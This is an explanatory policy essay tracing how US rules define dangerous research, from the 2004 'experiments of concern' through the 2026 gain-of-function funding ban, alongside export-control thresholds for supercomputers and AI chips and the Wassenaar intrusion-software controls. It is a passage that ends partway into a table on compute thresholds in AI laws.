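Laboratories must register the organisms on the select agent list, but the list places few limits on what they may do with them. An experiment can also turn a fairly harmless organism into a dangerous one that is not on any list. For more than 20 years, American officials have tried to define which experiments need extra scrutiny. They first defined them by their outcomes, then tied the definition to a list of organisms so that universities could apply it, and dropped that list in July 2026.

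### From experiments of concern to DURC

In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink described seven "experiments of concern" without naming any organisms. They included experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen more transmissible, change which species it can infect or help it evade detection. The committee wanted the local committees that already checked genetic engineering proposals to review these experiments before they began, but it did not propose a ban.

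On the committee's advice, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In 2007 the board proposed defining dual-use research of concern (DURC) as research "reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. Almost any finding in microbiology might eventually help somebody do harm, so the definition's scope depended on how people interpreted "reasonably" and "directly". It covered deliberate misuse of the results, not laboratory accidents. The definition remained a proposal for five years.

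### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 scientists learned that two laboratories had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals. The natural virus had killed about 60 percent of the people it infected but rarely spread beyond those who handled or ate infected poultry (Schmidt 2021, *Gain-of-function research*). The two teams were preparing to publish in *Science* and *Nature*, and in December the advisory board asked both journals to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work. The following month flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the board read revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Both papers came out within months.

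The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research, and H5N1 was already a select agent, but no rule had required anyone to ask beforehand what the experiments might produce. By the time the advisory board considered the experiments, the only decision left was how much of the results to publish.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The White House issued the first government-wide DURC policy on March 29, 2012. It told funding agencies to look for research that used any of 15 agents or toxins, among them H5N1, Ebola virus and the plague bacterium, and that they could reasonably expect to do at least one of seven things:

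- enhance the harmful consequences of the agent
- disrupt immunity, or the effectiveness of a vaccine, without clinical or agricultural justification
- confer resistance to useful treatments or preventive measures, or help the agent evade detection
- increase its stability, its transmissibility or the ability to disseminate it
- alter its host range or its tropism (the tissues it infects)
- make a host population more susceptible to it
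- recreate an eradicated or extinct agent on the list

A project that met both conditions also had to fit a version of the board's DURC definition. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012), the agency and the scientists would then usually agree on a plan to reduce the risk. If that was not enough, the government could classify the research or stop funding it.

*New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) described that year's rules as a direct response to the bird flu controversy. A final policy for universities came in September 2014. It required federally funded scientists working with the 15 agents to alert their institutions to possible dual-use problems, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*.

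The list made screening easy because a university officer could rule out nearly every laboratory on campus by asking which organisms it used. Only the few that remained needed experts to judge the possible effects of their work. But the policy did not cover projects that used nothing on the list, however alarming their likely outcomes. The list had 15 names, none of them a coronavirus, and it did not change until the government replaced the policy in 2024.

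### The pause and the pandemic framework

A series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 shifted attention from the misuse of research to the escape of pathogens. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that officials could reasonably anticipate would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. This rule again combined a short list with an outcome test, but it stopped new funding instead of triggering a review. It lasted until December 2017.

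The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then replaced the pause with a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms control group's panel of scientists, wrote that it closed six years of debate over H5N1, though perhaps not for good. The framework had no list of organisms. It applied when an experiment would probably create or use a pathogen that met two conditions because someone had enhanced it:

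1. It was likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide and uncontrollable spread among people.
2. It was likely to be highly virulent, causing significant illness or death.

The framework excluded naturally occurring pathogens, surveillance, and vaccine production. In its first five years, the department's panel reviewed only a handful of projects.

The Covid-19 pandemic exposed a weakness in the second condition. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out that Covid has a lower fatality rate than smallpox or Ebola but was so contagious that it devastated the world. A laboratory virus like it might not have counted as "highly virulent". A second weakness concerned animal viruses. NIH had paid for studies in Wuhan, China, that manipulated bat coronaviruses distantly related to the pandemic virus. It decided that the studies fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that those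 viruses could infect people. That was a poor reason to skip the review, because an experiment might give a virus this ability.

### The policy that merged them

By then the government had one set of rules about misuse and another about pandemics. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH policy official, told a Senate committee that the system mixed laws, regulations and guidelines built on two related ideas, biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety means protecting people from pathogens, and biosecurity means keeping pathogens away from people who would use them for harm. But she thought the system was arguably the most rigorous in the world (Wolinetz, 2024).

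In May 2024 the White House merged the two sets. Category 1 of the new policy continued DURC with nine outcomes and a much longer list that included every select agent and most other pathogens that require high-containment laboratories. Category 2 continued the pandemic framework, but the pathogen now only had to be likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need review, though fewer than under a proposal the advisory board made the year before. That proposal would have applied the DURC effects to any human, animal or plant pathogen.

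Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu papers, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he wanted the public to learn more about the risky projects under review.

People who would have to run the system were less satisfied. In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists discussed the policy at a two-day workshop in Reno. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, report that participants supported its goals but found key terms undefined and expected institutions to interpret it differently. One said that colleagues "literally don't know how to apply this". The participants were invited, not randomly chosen, so the workshop can't show how common these views were. But they were experienced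 specialists, and they found the policy unclear even though it still included a list.

### Executive Order 14292

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing the White House science office to replace the policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research until the replacement was ready. Scientists use "gain of function" for any new ability they give an organism, and most of these abilities are harmless. The order defined the dangerous kind by a version of the 2012 effects and removed the list of agents.

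A writer for biosafetynow, a newsletter that favors tighter rules, welcomed the order and thought the 2024 policy had failed to deal with dangerous work. Several experts worried that the order's wording could curtail studies with little risk and high potential benefit, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Lipsitch gave the order cautious support.

NIH had to apply the definition before anyone had explained it. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) of June 18 announced that it would terminate or suspend such research. The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) gave its scientists until June 30, 12 days after the announcement, to check their own projects. NIH paused 40 projects that year. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the dispute, about half concerned tuberculosis, and some were antibody studies with no direct connection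 to a pathogen. Tuberculosis is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, and the 2024 policy had deliberately left it out of Category 1. But much tuberculosis research concerns drug resistance, which is one of the effects in the order.

### The 2026 policy

The replacement took 441 days instead of 120. The science office approved it on July 20, 2026, and the administration released it on July 28. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announces "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It replaces the 2024 policy and the 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules, but leaves the select agent regulations in force.

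The policy bans federal funding for DGOF research, which has three elements.

1. *A biological agent.* This is any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food, water or materials, or damage natural resources. Bread mold qualifies.
2. *One of seven outcomes.* These are the 2012 effects with small changes. The research must seek the outcome, achieve it or have "a substantial risk" of achieving it.
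3. *Serious consequences.* The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system or heavy trade losses for an important farm product.

Small changes to the outcomes widened what the policy covers. The 2012 policy covered work that undermined a vaccine only if it lacked "clinical or agricultural justification", and the 2026 version drops that condition. In 2012, recreating an extinct agent counted only if the agent was on the list, while any extinct agent now counts. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the first outcome. These would be microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known life, and scientists have warned that existing organisms would have no immune defenses against them. Nobody has made one, so experts could disagree about what it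 would do. The drafters avoided that dispute by naming mirror organisms explicitly, as a list would.

The third element, the requirement of serious consequences, does the most to keep harmless research out. For example, outcome five is "altering" a host range, which literally includes making a pig virus unable to infect pigs. Only the third element excludes such a project.

The policy has a second category below the ban, "potential" DGOF, for research that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and in serious consequences. The government may fund this work after an outside review. Under the policy's glossary, an outcome has potential when experts "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't define any of these phrases with a number. If experts estimate the chance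 of an outcome at one in a million, the project is presumably outside both categories, and if they estimate it at one in two, the project is presumably banned. If their estimate is one in 20, a scientist can't tell from the text whether to expect no review, a review or a ban.

The word "seeks" also makes the ban depend on a team's purpose. If a team aims at one of the outcomes and success could have serious consequences, the ban applies even if the team will probably fail. The same work done for another reason, with the same odds, may need only a review.

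### Who decides

Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to that decision in writing. An official at the institution then certifies the application. If the work is potential DGOF, an institutional committee of at least five qualified members helps the researcher analyze the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must ensure that no DGOF research takes place, so it can't make a banned experiment eligible for funding.

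The proposal then goes to a single "independent third-party review body" for the whole government, which is supposed to answer within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The funding agencies set up the body, which includes government officials and outside experts, and they consider its recommendations. Its members' names are public, and it must report every year. It may also audit up to 25 percent of scientists' attestations that their work falls outside the categories.

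A project's classification can change after it is funded. A researcher whose project may have become dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The same can happen to a researcher who fails to recognize an unexpected DGOF result, and the government may treat one scientist's violation as the university's. Grant agreements must also make compliance "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly made false statements to get paid.

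### What stays outside

The ban applies only to federally funded research. A company with no federal funding may do the same experiment, subject to other laws. The policy encourages such companies to adopt similar oversight, and those that don't might lose eligibility for future grants and contracts. Universities that take federal life sciences money must watch for potential DGOF and DGOF research funded by other sponsors and report it once a year, but the policy doesn't require them to stop it. According to a footnote in the policy, ending DGOF research nationwide would require an act of Congress. A working group is to consider options for private research.

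Purely computational work is exempt too, even if it uses software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) observed that the drafters had raised the risks of artificial intelligence but had not banned its use in hazardous biology. Instead, a group of agencies will monitor the area. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) tells scientists that the policy applies to all life sciences research, including computer-based work. This is correct for the general duty to evaluate research, but a reader could think the ban applies as well.

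The policy also bars federal money for life sciences research in countries of concern or with foreign institutions or individuals of concern. This ban depends on who does the work and where, regardless of the experiment.

### One project under four sets of rules

Suppose a university team wants a federal grant to study a virus that infects wild animals. The virus has never infected people, is on no government list and does not require a high-containment laboratory. Experts see a real chance that the work will enable the virus to infect a farm animal, though the team is not trying to change which animals it infects.

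| Rules | Does the virus count? | Does the outcome count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 DURC policy | No, it is not one of the 15 agents | Yes | No review |
| 2017 pandemic framework | Yes, any pathogen can | Only if the new virus would probably spread widely among people and make them very ill | Probably no review |
| 2024 policy | Not in Category 1; possibly in Category 2 | Yes in Category 1; in Category 2, only with a likely human pandemic threat | Probably no review |
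| 2026 policy | Yes, any biological agent | Yes, if the consequences could be serious | Outside review or a ban |

Under the 2026 policy, the team would next have to consider the consequences. If the farm animal is important to the economy and other countries would stop buying its meat, the project is at least potential DGOF. It then needs the institutional committee, a risk plan and the outside review. If reviewers think the risk of widening the host range is "substantial", the government can't fund it. If the animal is rarely farmed and the infection is mild, the project is outside both categories, but the lead researcher must still attest to that.

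What the rules require also depends on who funds the project. If a private foundation paid for it at the same university, the university would have to report it but could let it continue. A company with no federal funding wouldn't have to report the project or stop it.

### The case for dropping the list

The example shows why outcome tests are useful, since a livestock epidemic is just as costly when the virus that causes it is not on a list. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, who asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. One such gap is the oversight of unlisted animal viruses. Lists also go out of date, as the 2012 policy did by leaving out coronaviruses. And an experiment may produce an organism that did not exist when officials wrote the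 list.

In a joint statement issued with the policy, HHS also presented the ban as a way to ensure that taxpayers never fund research that could threaten lives or strain the health system. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Director Jay Bhattacharya called the ban the first explicit prohibition on such research. The 2014 pause had stopped funding for some of the same experiments, but it was temporary and covered only three kinds of virus.

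### Vagueness, caution and preparedness

Microbiologists replied that the test was too vague to follow. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the difference between DGOF and potential DGOF "ambiguous as written" and objected to the combination of broad definitions and high penalties. Lipsitch, who had given the 2024 policy an A minus, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the ways of implementing the new one ranged from "too permissive to too restrictive".

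Both errors are plausible because scientists judge their own work. Review might delay a project by three months, while wrongly skipping it could lose the team five years of federal funding. A scientist who compared only the time lost would send a project for review whenever the chance of a later finding against it was above one in 20. More cautious scientists may abandon the topic. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon she thought the policy was intended to chill infectious disease research in general. But at least three-quarters of negative attestations in any year will not be audited, so a careless or dishonest applicant has a good chance of avoiding review.

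The test also depends on what experts would expect, and experts disagree. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that researchers had tried to use its models to plan experiments on bird flu. Pandora Report's *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026) noted that some security experts were alarmed, while the virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of the work resembled ordinary virology. Since specialists disagree even about a public case, a five-person university committee will struggle to judge some of its own.

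Critics worried about preparedness say the ban will stop research needed for vaccines and early warning. Allen Segal, the microbiology society's chief strategy officer, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of "taking the risk of prohibiting research" (quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). How much the country would lose depends on whether safer experiments can answer the same questions, which scientists were debating long before the policy. Gillum and colleagues report that Lipsitch and others think less hazardous substitutes could provide many of the benefits, while some virologists reply that substitutes often fail to capture how the real virus behaves.

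Part of the government's answer came before these complaints. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, said the policy turned "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard" and was not meant to impede basic or applied research. According to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), Bhattacharya said that the overwhelming majority of biomedical research brings enormous benefits. The policy says it does not prohibit essential medical products or countermeasures against bioterrorism, and it allows faster reviews in emergencies.

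These assurances are less useful to scientists than the 2017 framework's outright exemptions for vaccine production and surveillance, because a researcher could check whether an exemption applied. The 2026 policy has a footnote under which reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm, and a statement of what the government does not intend. Scientists cannot use either to determine in advance whether the policy covers their work. The new policy does set a single standard, but its test of "non-trivial likelihood" is not obviously less subjective than the policies it replaced.

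The work involved in applying the outcome test is a further reason to doubt it. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards favors a standard when cases are rare and varied, as truly dangerous experiments are. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, said in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do gain-of-function research of concern. But the 2026 policy applies its standard to every federally funded life sciences proposal, most of which have nothing to do with such work. Under the 2012 list, universities did not have to make that judgment for every proposal. A middle course would be to publish a list of research presumed to be outside the categories and apply the outcome test to everything else.

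### Waiting for the guidance

Agencies could still supply such a list in their guidance, along with worked examples and a definition of "substantial risk". In September, Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, a biosafety specialist, tried to help from outside the agencies by circulating a draft white paper and asking laboratories and universities to add examples of where the policy needed clarifying.

The policy sets two deadlines for the guidance. One section gives agencies 120 days, until November 17, 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until January 16, 2027. The review body was due in mid-October. By early December, there was little public sign of either the guidance or the review body. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects flagged as potential DGOF will stay paused until both are in place. The tuberculosis studies that NIH stopped in 2025 have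 thus gone more than a year without a decision on whether they meet the government's definition of dangerous research.

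## What happens when the boundary is a technical number or feature?

Under American export controls, sellers need a government license to send certain products, software or know-how abroad. Sellers must classify a product before it ships, often knowing little about the buyer, so the rules define most goods by numbers and features in the product's specifications. This usually makes classification easier for a computer exporter than for biologists, who must estimate what an experiment could cause to know whether the 2026 research policy covers it.

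### Supercomputers and the MTOPS limit

Fast computers can simulate nuclear explosions and help engineers design missiles. In the 1990s the Commerce Department rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters could calculate a machine's MTOPS from its design, without running it, by adding up the operations all its processors could perform in one second under ideal conditions and adjusting for the size of the numbers they handled. MTOPS was a proxy for military usefulness, much as training compute is a proxy for what an AI model can do.

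In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed a license, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). There were only a few supercomputers in the world then, and American firms had made almost all of them. In 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan faced no limit, countries such as Iran could buy almost nothing, and the third tier had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table gives the general limit before 1996 and the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier from then on.

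| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Computers at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | A few supercomputers, rated in the low hundreds |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Powerful computers still almost all stand-alone machines |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Machines of 4,000 to 5,000 already sold worldwide |
| 1999 | 12,300 | Clusters of ordinary computers reaching about 70,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | A US weapons laboratory confirms the cluster figure |
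| August 2000 | 28,000 | Fastest mass-market processor rated 3,000 to 4,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | Single processors of about 6,100 arriving |
| 2002 | 190,000 | One firm selling a 32-processor server near the limit |

The limit doubled about once a year for a decade. By 2004, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the level that defined a supercomputer in 1992.

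Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer launched in 1999, fell under an export limit that had not yet been raised. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* reports that even the cheapest model faced export restrictions until January 2000. Apple used this in its advertising, but "ban" overstated the restriction. A Federal Register (1999) notice shows that civilian buyers in the third tier could by then buy machines of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a license. Military buyers faced a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS, and exporters had to notify the government before any sale above that level.

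Because military buyers had a separate limit, exporters had to check the purpose of a sale as well as the technical number. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to violating export laws and paid an $8.5 million fine after 17 computers went to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The government abolished the separate military limit in 2000.

### Clusters and the auditors

The limit applied to each machine, so a buyer could import many computers that needed no license and link them together. In *Export Controls* (2000), Congress's audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), called the control system "ineffective" because people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, above the limit of 28,000. One Indian computing center that the United States had flagged as a weapons risk was advertising its own cluster design.

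They also found that MTOPS was a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or move it between processors. A 1997 meeting of officials, academics and industry representatives had found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

Clusters weren't a perfect substitute for a supercomputer. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the auditors that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. A Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that clusters did not provide comparable capabilities, while the State Department argued the next year that clustering had made the controls ineffective. Both views can be right for different work. A cluster does well on a problem that splits into independent pieces and badly on one whose pieces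 must constantly exchange data, and MTOPS did not measure this difference.

The auditors also criticized how officials chose the numbers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reported that officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, when their main study had concluded that machines below 4,000 or 5,000 were already impossible to control. In 2000 the government expected a mass-market machine of 26,000 MTOPS to appear within months, so it set the limit at 28,000. The government's report to Congress discussed 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers up to that level. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the 2002 increase from 85,000 to 190,000 was based on a forecast that ten named companies would soon sell such machines, but only one did.

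Officials had a reasonable argument for following the market, since a license requirement achieves little when the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. But the number then tracked what was on sale, even though a computer that was useful for weapons design in 1996 was just as useful in 2002. A fixed number becomes outdated because the technology improves while the danger at any given level of performance stays much the same. Officials can either leave the number alone, so that it covers ordinary office equipment, or raise it and release machines they once thought dangerous.

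### The 2006 replacement

In 2006 the department replaced MTOPS with a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the Commerce agency that runs export controls, explains that the old formula gave too much credit to cheap mass-market processors. The new one counts only high-precision arithmetic, the kind that scientific simulations use. It multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight, which is 0.9 for vector processors (specialized chips that apply one instruction to many numbers at once) and 0.3 for others, and adds up the results:

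adjusted performance = sum of (weight × peak speed)

The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine reached it at a peak of about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary machine at 2.5 trillion. The weights counted vector machines more heavily because officials thought they mattered more for national security, and this made the number a better proxy.

The new limit became outdated too, and by the early 2020s the corresponding figure was 70, more than 90 times higher. Old numbers can also remain in less noticed parts of the rules. While drafting the 2006 change, the Bureau found a provision on license processing that still used 500 MTOPS, which officials had "repeatedly overlooked" each time they raised the main limit.

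### AI chips under the 2022 rule

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips used to train AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it met two conditions.

1. *Processing performance of at least 4,800.* The exporter multiplies the trillions of operations the chip can perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.
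2. *Link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second.* This is the rate at which the chip can exchange data with other chips.

Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so the link test addressed the weakness that clusters had exposed in the MTOPS limit. It also made the rule easy for manufacturers to avoid, because a chip that did not meet both conditions was not restricted.

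Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, had two main chips for AI training, the A100 and the newer H100. Within weeks of the rule it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it slowed the H100's links too and called the result the H800. Both modified chips kept their full processing performance for AI work.

The slower links made training less efficient, but engineers could partly compensate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s and adapted its software to their limits. The controls still hurt the company, whose founder said that year that his main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

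### Performance density

The government closed this route in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) said that some chips outside the first rule were nearly as good for training AI models. It dropped the link test and so covered any chip scoring 4,800 or more.

On its own, this change would have encouraged manufacturers to sell smaller chips in larger numbers. The Bureau therefore added performance density, a chip's processing score divided by its area in square millimeters. For example, a chip of 800 square millimeters that scores 4,800 has a density of 6. If the manufacturer cuts the design into three equal chips, each scores 1,600 but still has a density of 6. All three need a license because the rule covers chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second, less restricted group includes weaker data-center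 chips, starting at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Nvidia then built the H20, which scores about 2,370 with a density of about 2.9. Its score is just below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is below 3.2, the threshold for chips that score above 1,600.

The 2023 rule also affected gaming cards. Its purpose test exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, but only if they score below 4,800. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300, so Nvidia released a slower version for China that scored about 4,700.

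| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| RTX 4090 | About 5,300 | Below 600 | Not covered | Covered |
| RTX 4090 D | About 4,700 | Below 600 | Not yet made | Not covered |
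| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | Not yet made | Not covered |

Products cluster just below a threshold because manufacturers can work out exactly how much performance to remove. Nvidia was obeying the rules, and most of its buyers wanted the fastest chip they could lawfully get. Drug networks similarly alter molecules to get around a drug schedule, but a chip maker can modify its product openly and advertise the result.

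A threshold also leaves manufacturers free to improve whatever it doesn't measure. The H20 reads data from its memory faster than the H100, which matters a great deal when a company is running a model rather than training one. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a license to export the H20 after all, then agreed that summer to grant licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

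The 2023 redraft also dropped a catch-all clause in the 2022 rule, which had extended the controls to any other listed item that matched the performance of a covered chip or computer. Exporters complained that they would have to check huge numbers of products, so the Bureau named nine categories instead. One commenter said only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. The Bureau disagreed, but it simplified the calculations and tightened the technical notes because companies had found several ways to work out the same score.

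### The chip rules in late 2026

In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse every application to export advanced chips to China. It began reviewing applications case by case for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review, although it is better than the H100, which the 2022 rule had blocked.

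A limit on selling chips also doesn't stop companies from renting them. In 2023 the Bureau noted reports of Chinese companies using restricted chips in data centers outside China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how a company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still pay for time on one. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), a rule meant to limit this took effect on November 19, 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries.

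The Commerce Department has also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have extended chip controls to most of the world. The department had already declined to enforce it. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, adds that companies headquartered in the United States received an exemption covering five countries. The November changes depend on who owns a data center and where it is, neither of which a performance score measures.

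### Intrusion software

A definition can describe what a product does, which avoids numbers and the need to keep them current. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 governments that coordinate export controls, tried this for hacking tools in December 2013. Researchers had found spyware from European companies on the devices of activists and journalists in countries such as Bahrain and Ethiopia, and several governments wanted to control its sale.

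The members defined "intrusion software" by its technical features. It had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to do one of two things:

- extract data from the device, or change data on it
- change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside

The controls applied to systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it. They did not apply to the software itself, so a traveler with an infected phone was not an illegal exporter.

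Spyware fits this description well, but so do many of the tools used to defend computers. Companies hire penetration testers to find weaknesses by breaking into their networks, which requires tools that get past protections. Suppose a researcher in Texas discovers a flaw in a phone made in South Korea. To prove that the flaw is serious, she writes code that defeats the phone's protections and makes it run her instructions. When she explains the code to the manufacturer, she may be exporting technology for developing intrusion software.

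The Commerce Department proposed to adopt the entry in May 2015, in a stricter form than many European governments had used. Exports to every country except Canada would need a license, and the department would normally refuse one for tools that could exploit flaws unknown to the manufacturer. Security companies and researchers objected in more than 250 comments. Google said it would need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands, partly because its own engineers discuss flaws across borders. Waiting for a license can do serious harm, since attackers can use a flaw until somebody fixes it. That July the department said it would write a new draft, and in 2016 the United States decided to renegotiate the entry itself.

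Supporters of the controls also gained new evidence in July 2015, when hackers published internal files from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. The files showed sales to governments with poor human rights records, including Sudan's. Europe had already adopted the Wassenaar entry, and its definition covered the company's spyware, but Italy had allowed exports under a broad license, which it withdrew in 2016.

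The Wassenaar members tried and failed to fix the controls in 2016, then agreed on changes in December 2017 that kept the technical definition but added exceptions. The controls on technology no longer apply when people report a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or exchange information in response to a cyberattack. The members also excluded ordinary software updates, and they narrowed the rule on tools that operate intrusion software to cover only tools that command and control it.

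These exceptions depend on who receives the information and why. The American version, which took effect in 2022, relies even more on recipient and purpose. It lets companies sell many controlled tools to most customers without a license, unless the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use them to break into a system without permission.

More precise technical wording could not have solved the problem, because a penetration tester and a spy can run identical code. The difference is whether the device's owner agreed to it. The drafters therefore had to add a purpose test, which is hard to apply because it requires proving what someone intended.

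### The case for numbers

Regulators nevertheless kept the thresholds in the chip rules, partly for the good reason that a number is easy to check. Under the 2022 rule, exporters must use the highest performance that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so a salesperson or customs officer can often classify a chip in minutes.

Numerical thresholds are also predictable. Nvidia could design the A800 with confidence because it knew the limit, and the same certainty helps the many companies whose products are far from it. A higher threshold can also reduce the government's work. After the 1996 changes, computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, although part of that reduction came from requiring exporters to screen their own buyers.

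A company also has little room to dispute a measurement. It can argue about whether its customer is military or whether a risk is "substantial", but not about whether a score of 4,992 exceeds a threshold of 4,800. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that some people defended even MTOPS on these grounds, as an imperfect benchmark that everyone could use when nobody had offered a better one.

These advantages depend on keeping the formula simple. The drafters of the 2006 measure considered adding the speed of memory and of links between processors, which would have made it a better guide to real performance. They decided that every alternative was hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers, so a more accurate measure would have been harder for outsiders to check.

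A firm numerical limit can also hide weak reasoning. Exporters had to obey the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers whether or not officials could explain where it came from. Kaplow's argument for settling a rule in advance depends on somebody doing the research first, but GAO repeatedly found that nobody had done it.

A technical threshold can select cases for review instead of deciding them, as the 2023 chip rule did for its less powerful group of chips. Exporters had to notify the Bureau before shipping these chips to China, and officials had 25 days to object. This gave people with access to intelligence a chance to look at the buyer.

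## Which AI models do the frontier laws cover?

Laws on advanced AI set thresholds for training compute, whereas export rules set them for chip speed. The European Union and three American states have enacted training-compute thresholds, which the table shows as of early December 2026.

| Law | Models covered | Who has the heaviest duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; "systemic risk" presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Every provider of a systemic-risk model | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
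| California, SB 53 | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Since January 1, 2026 |
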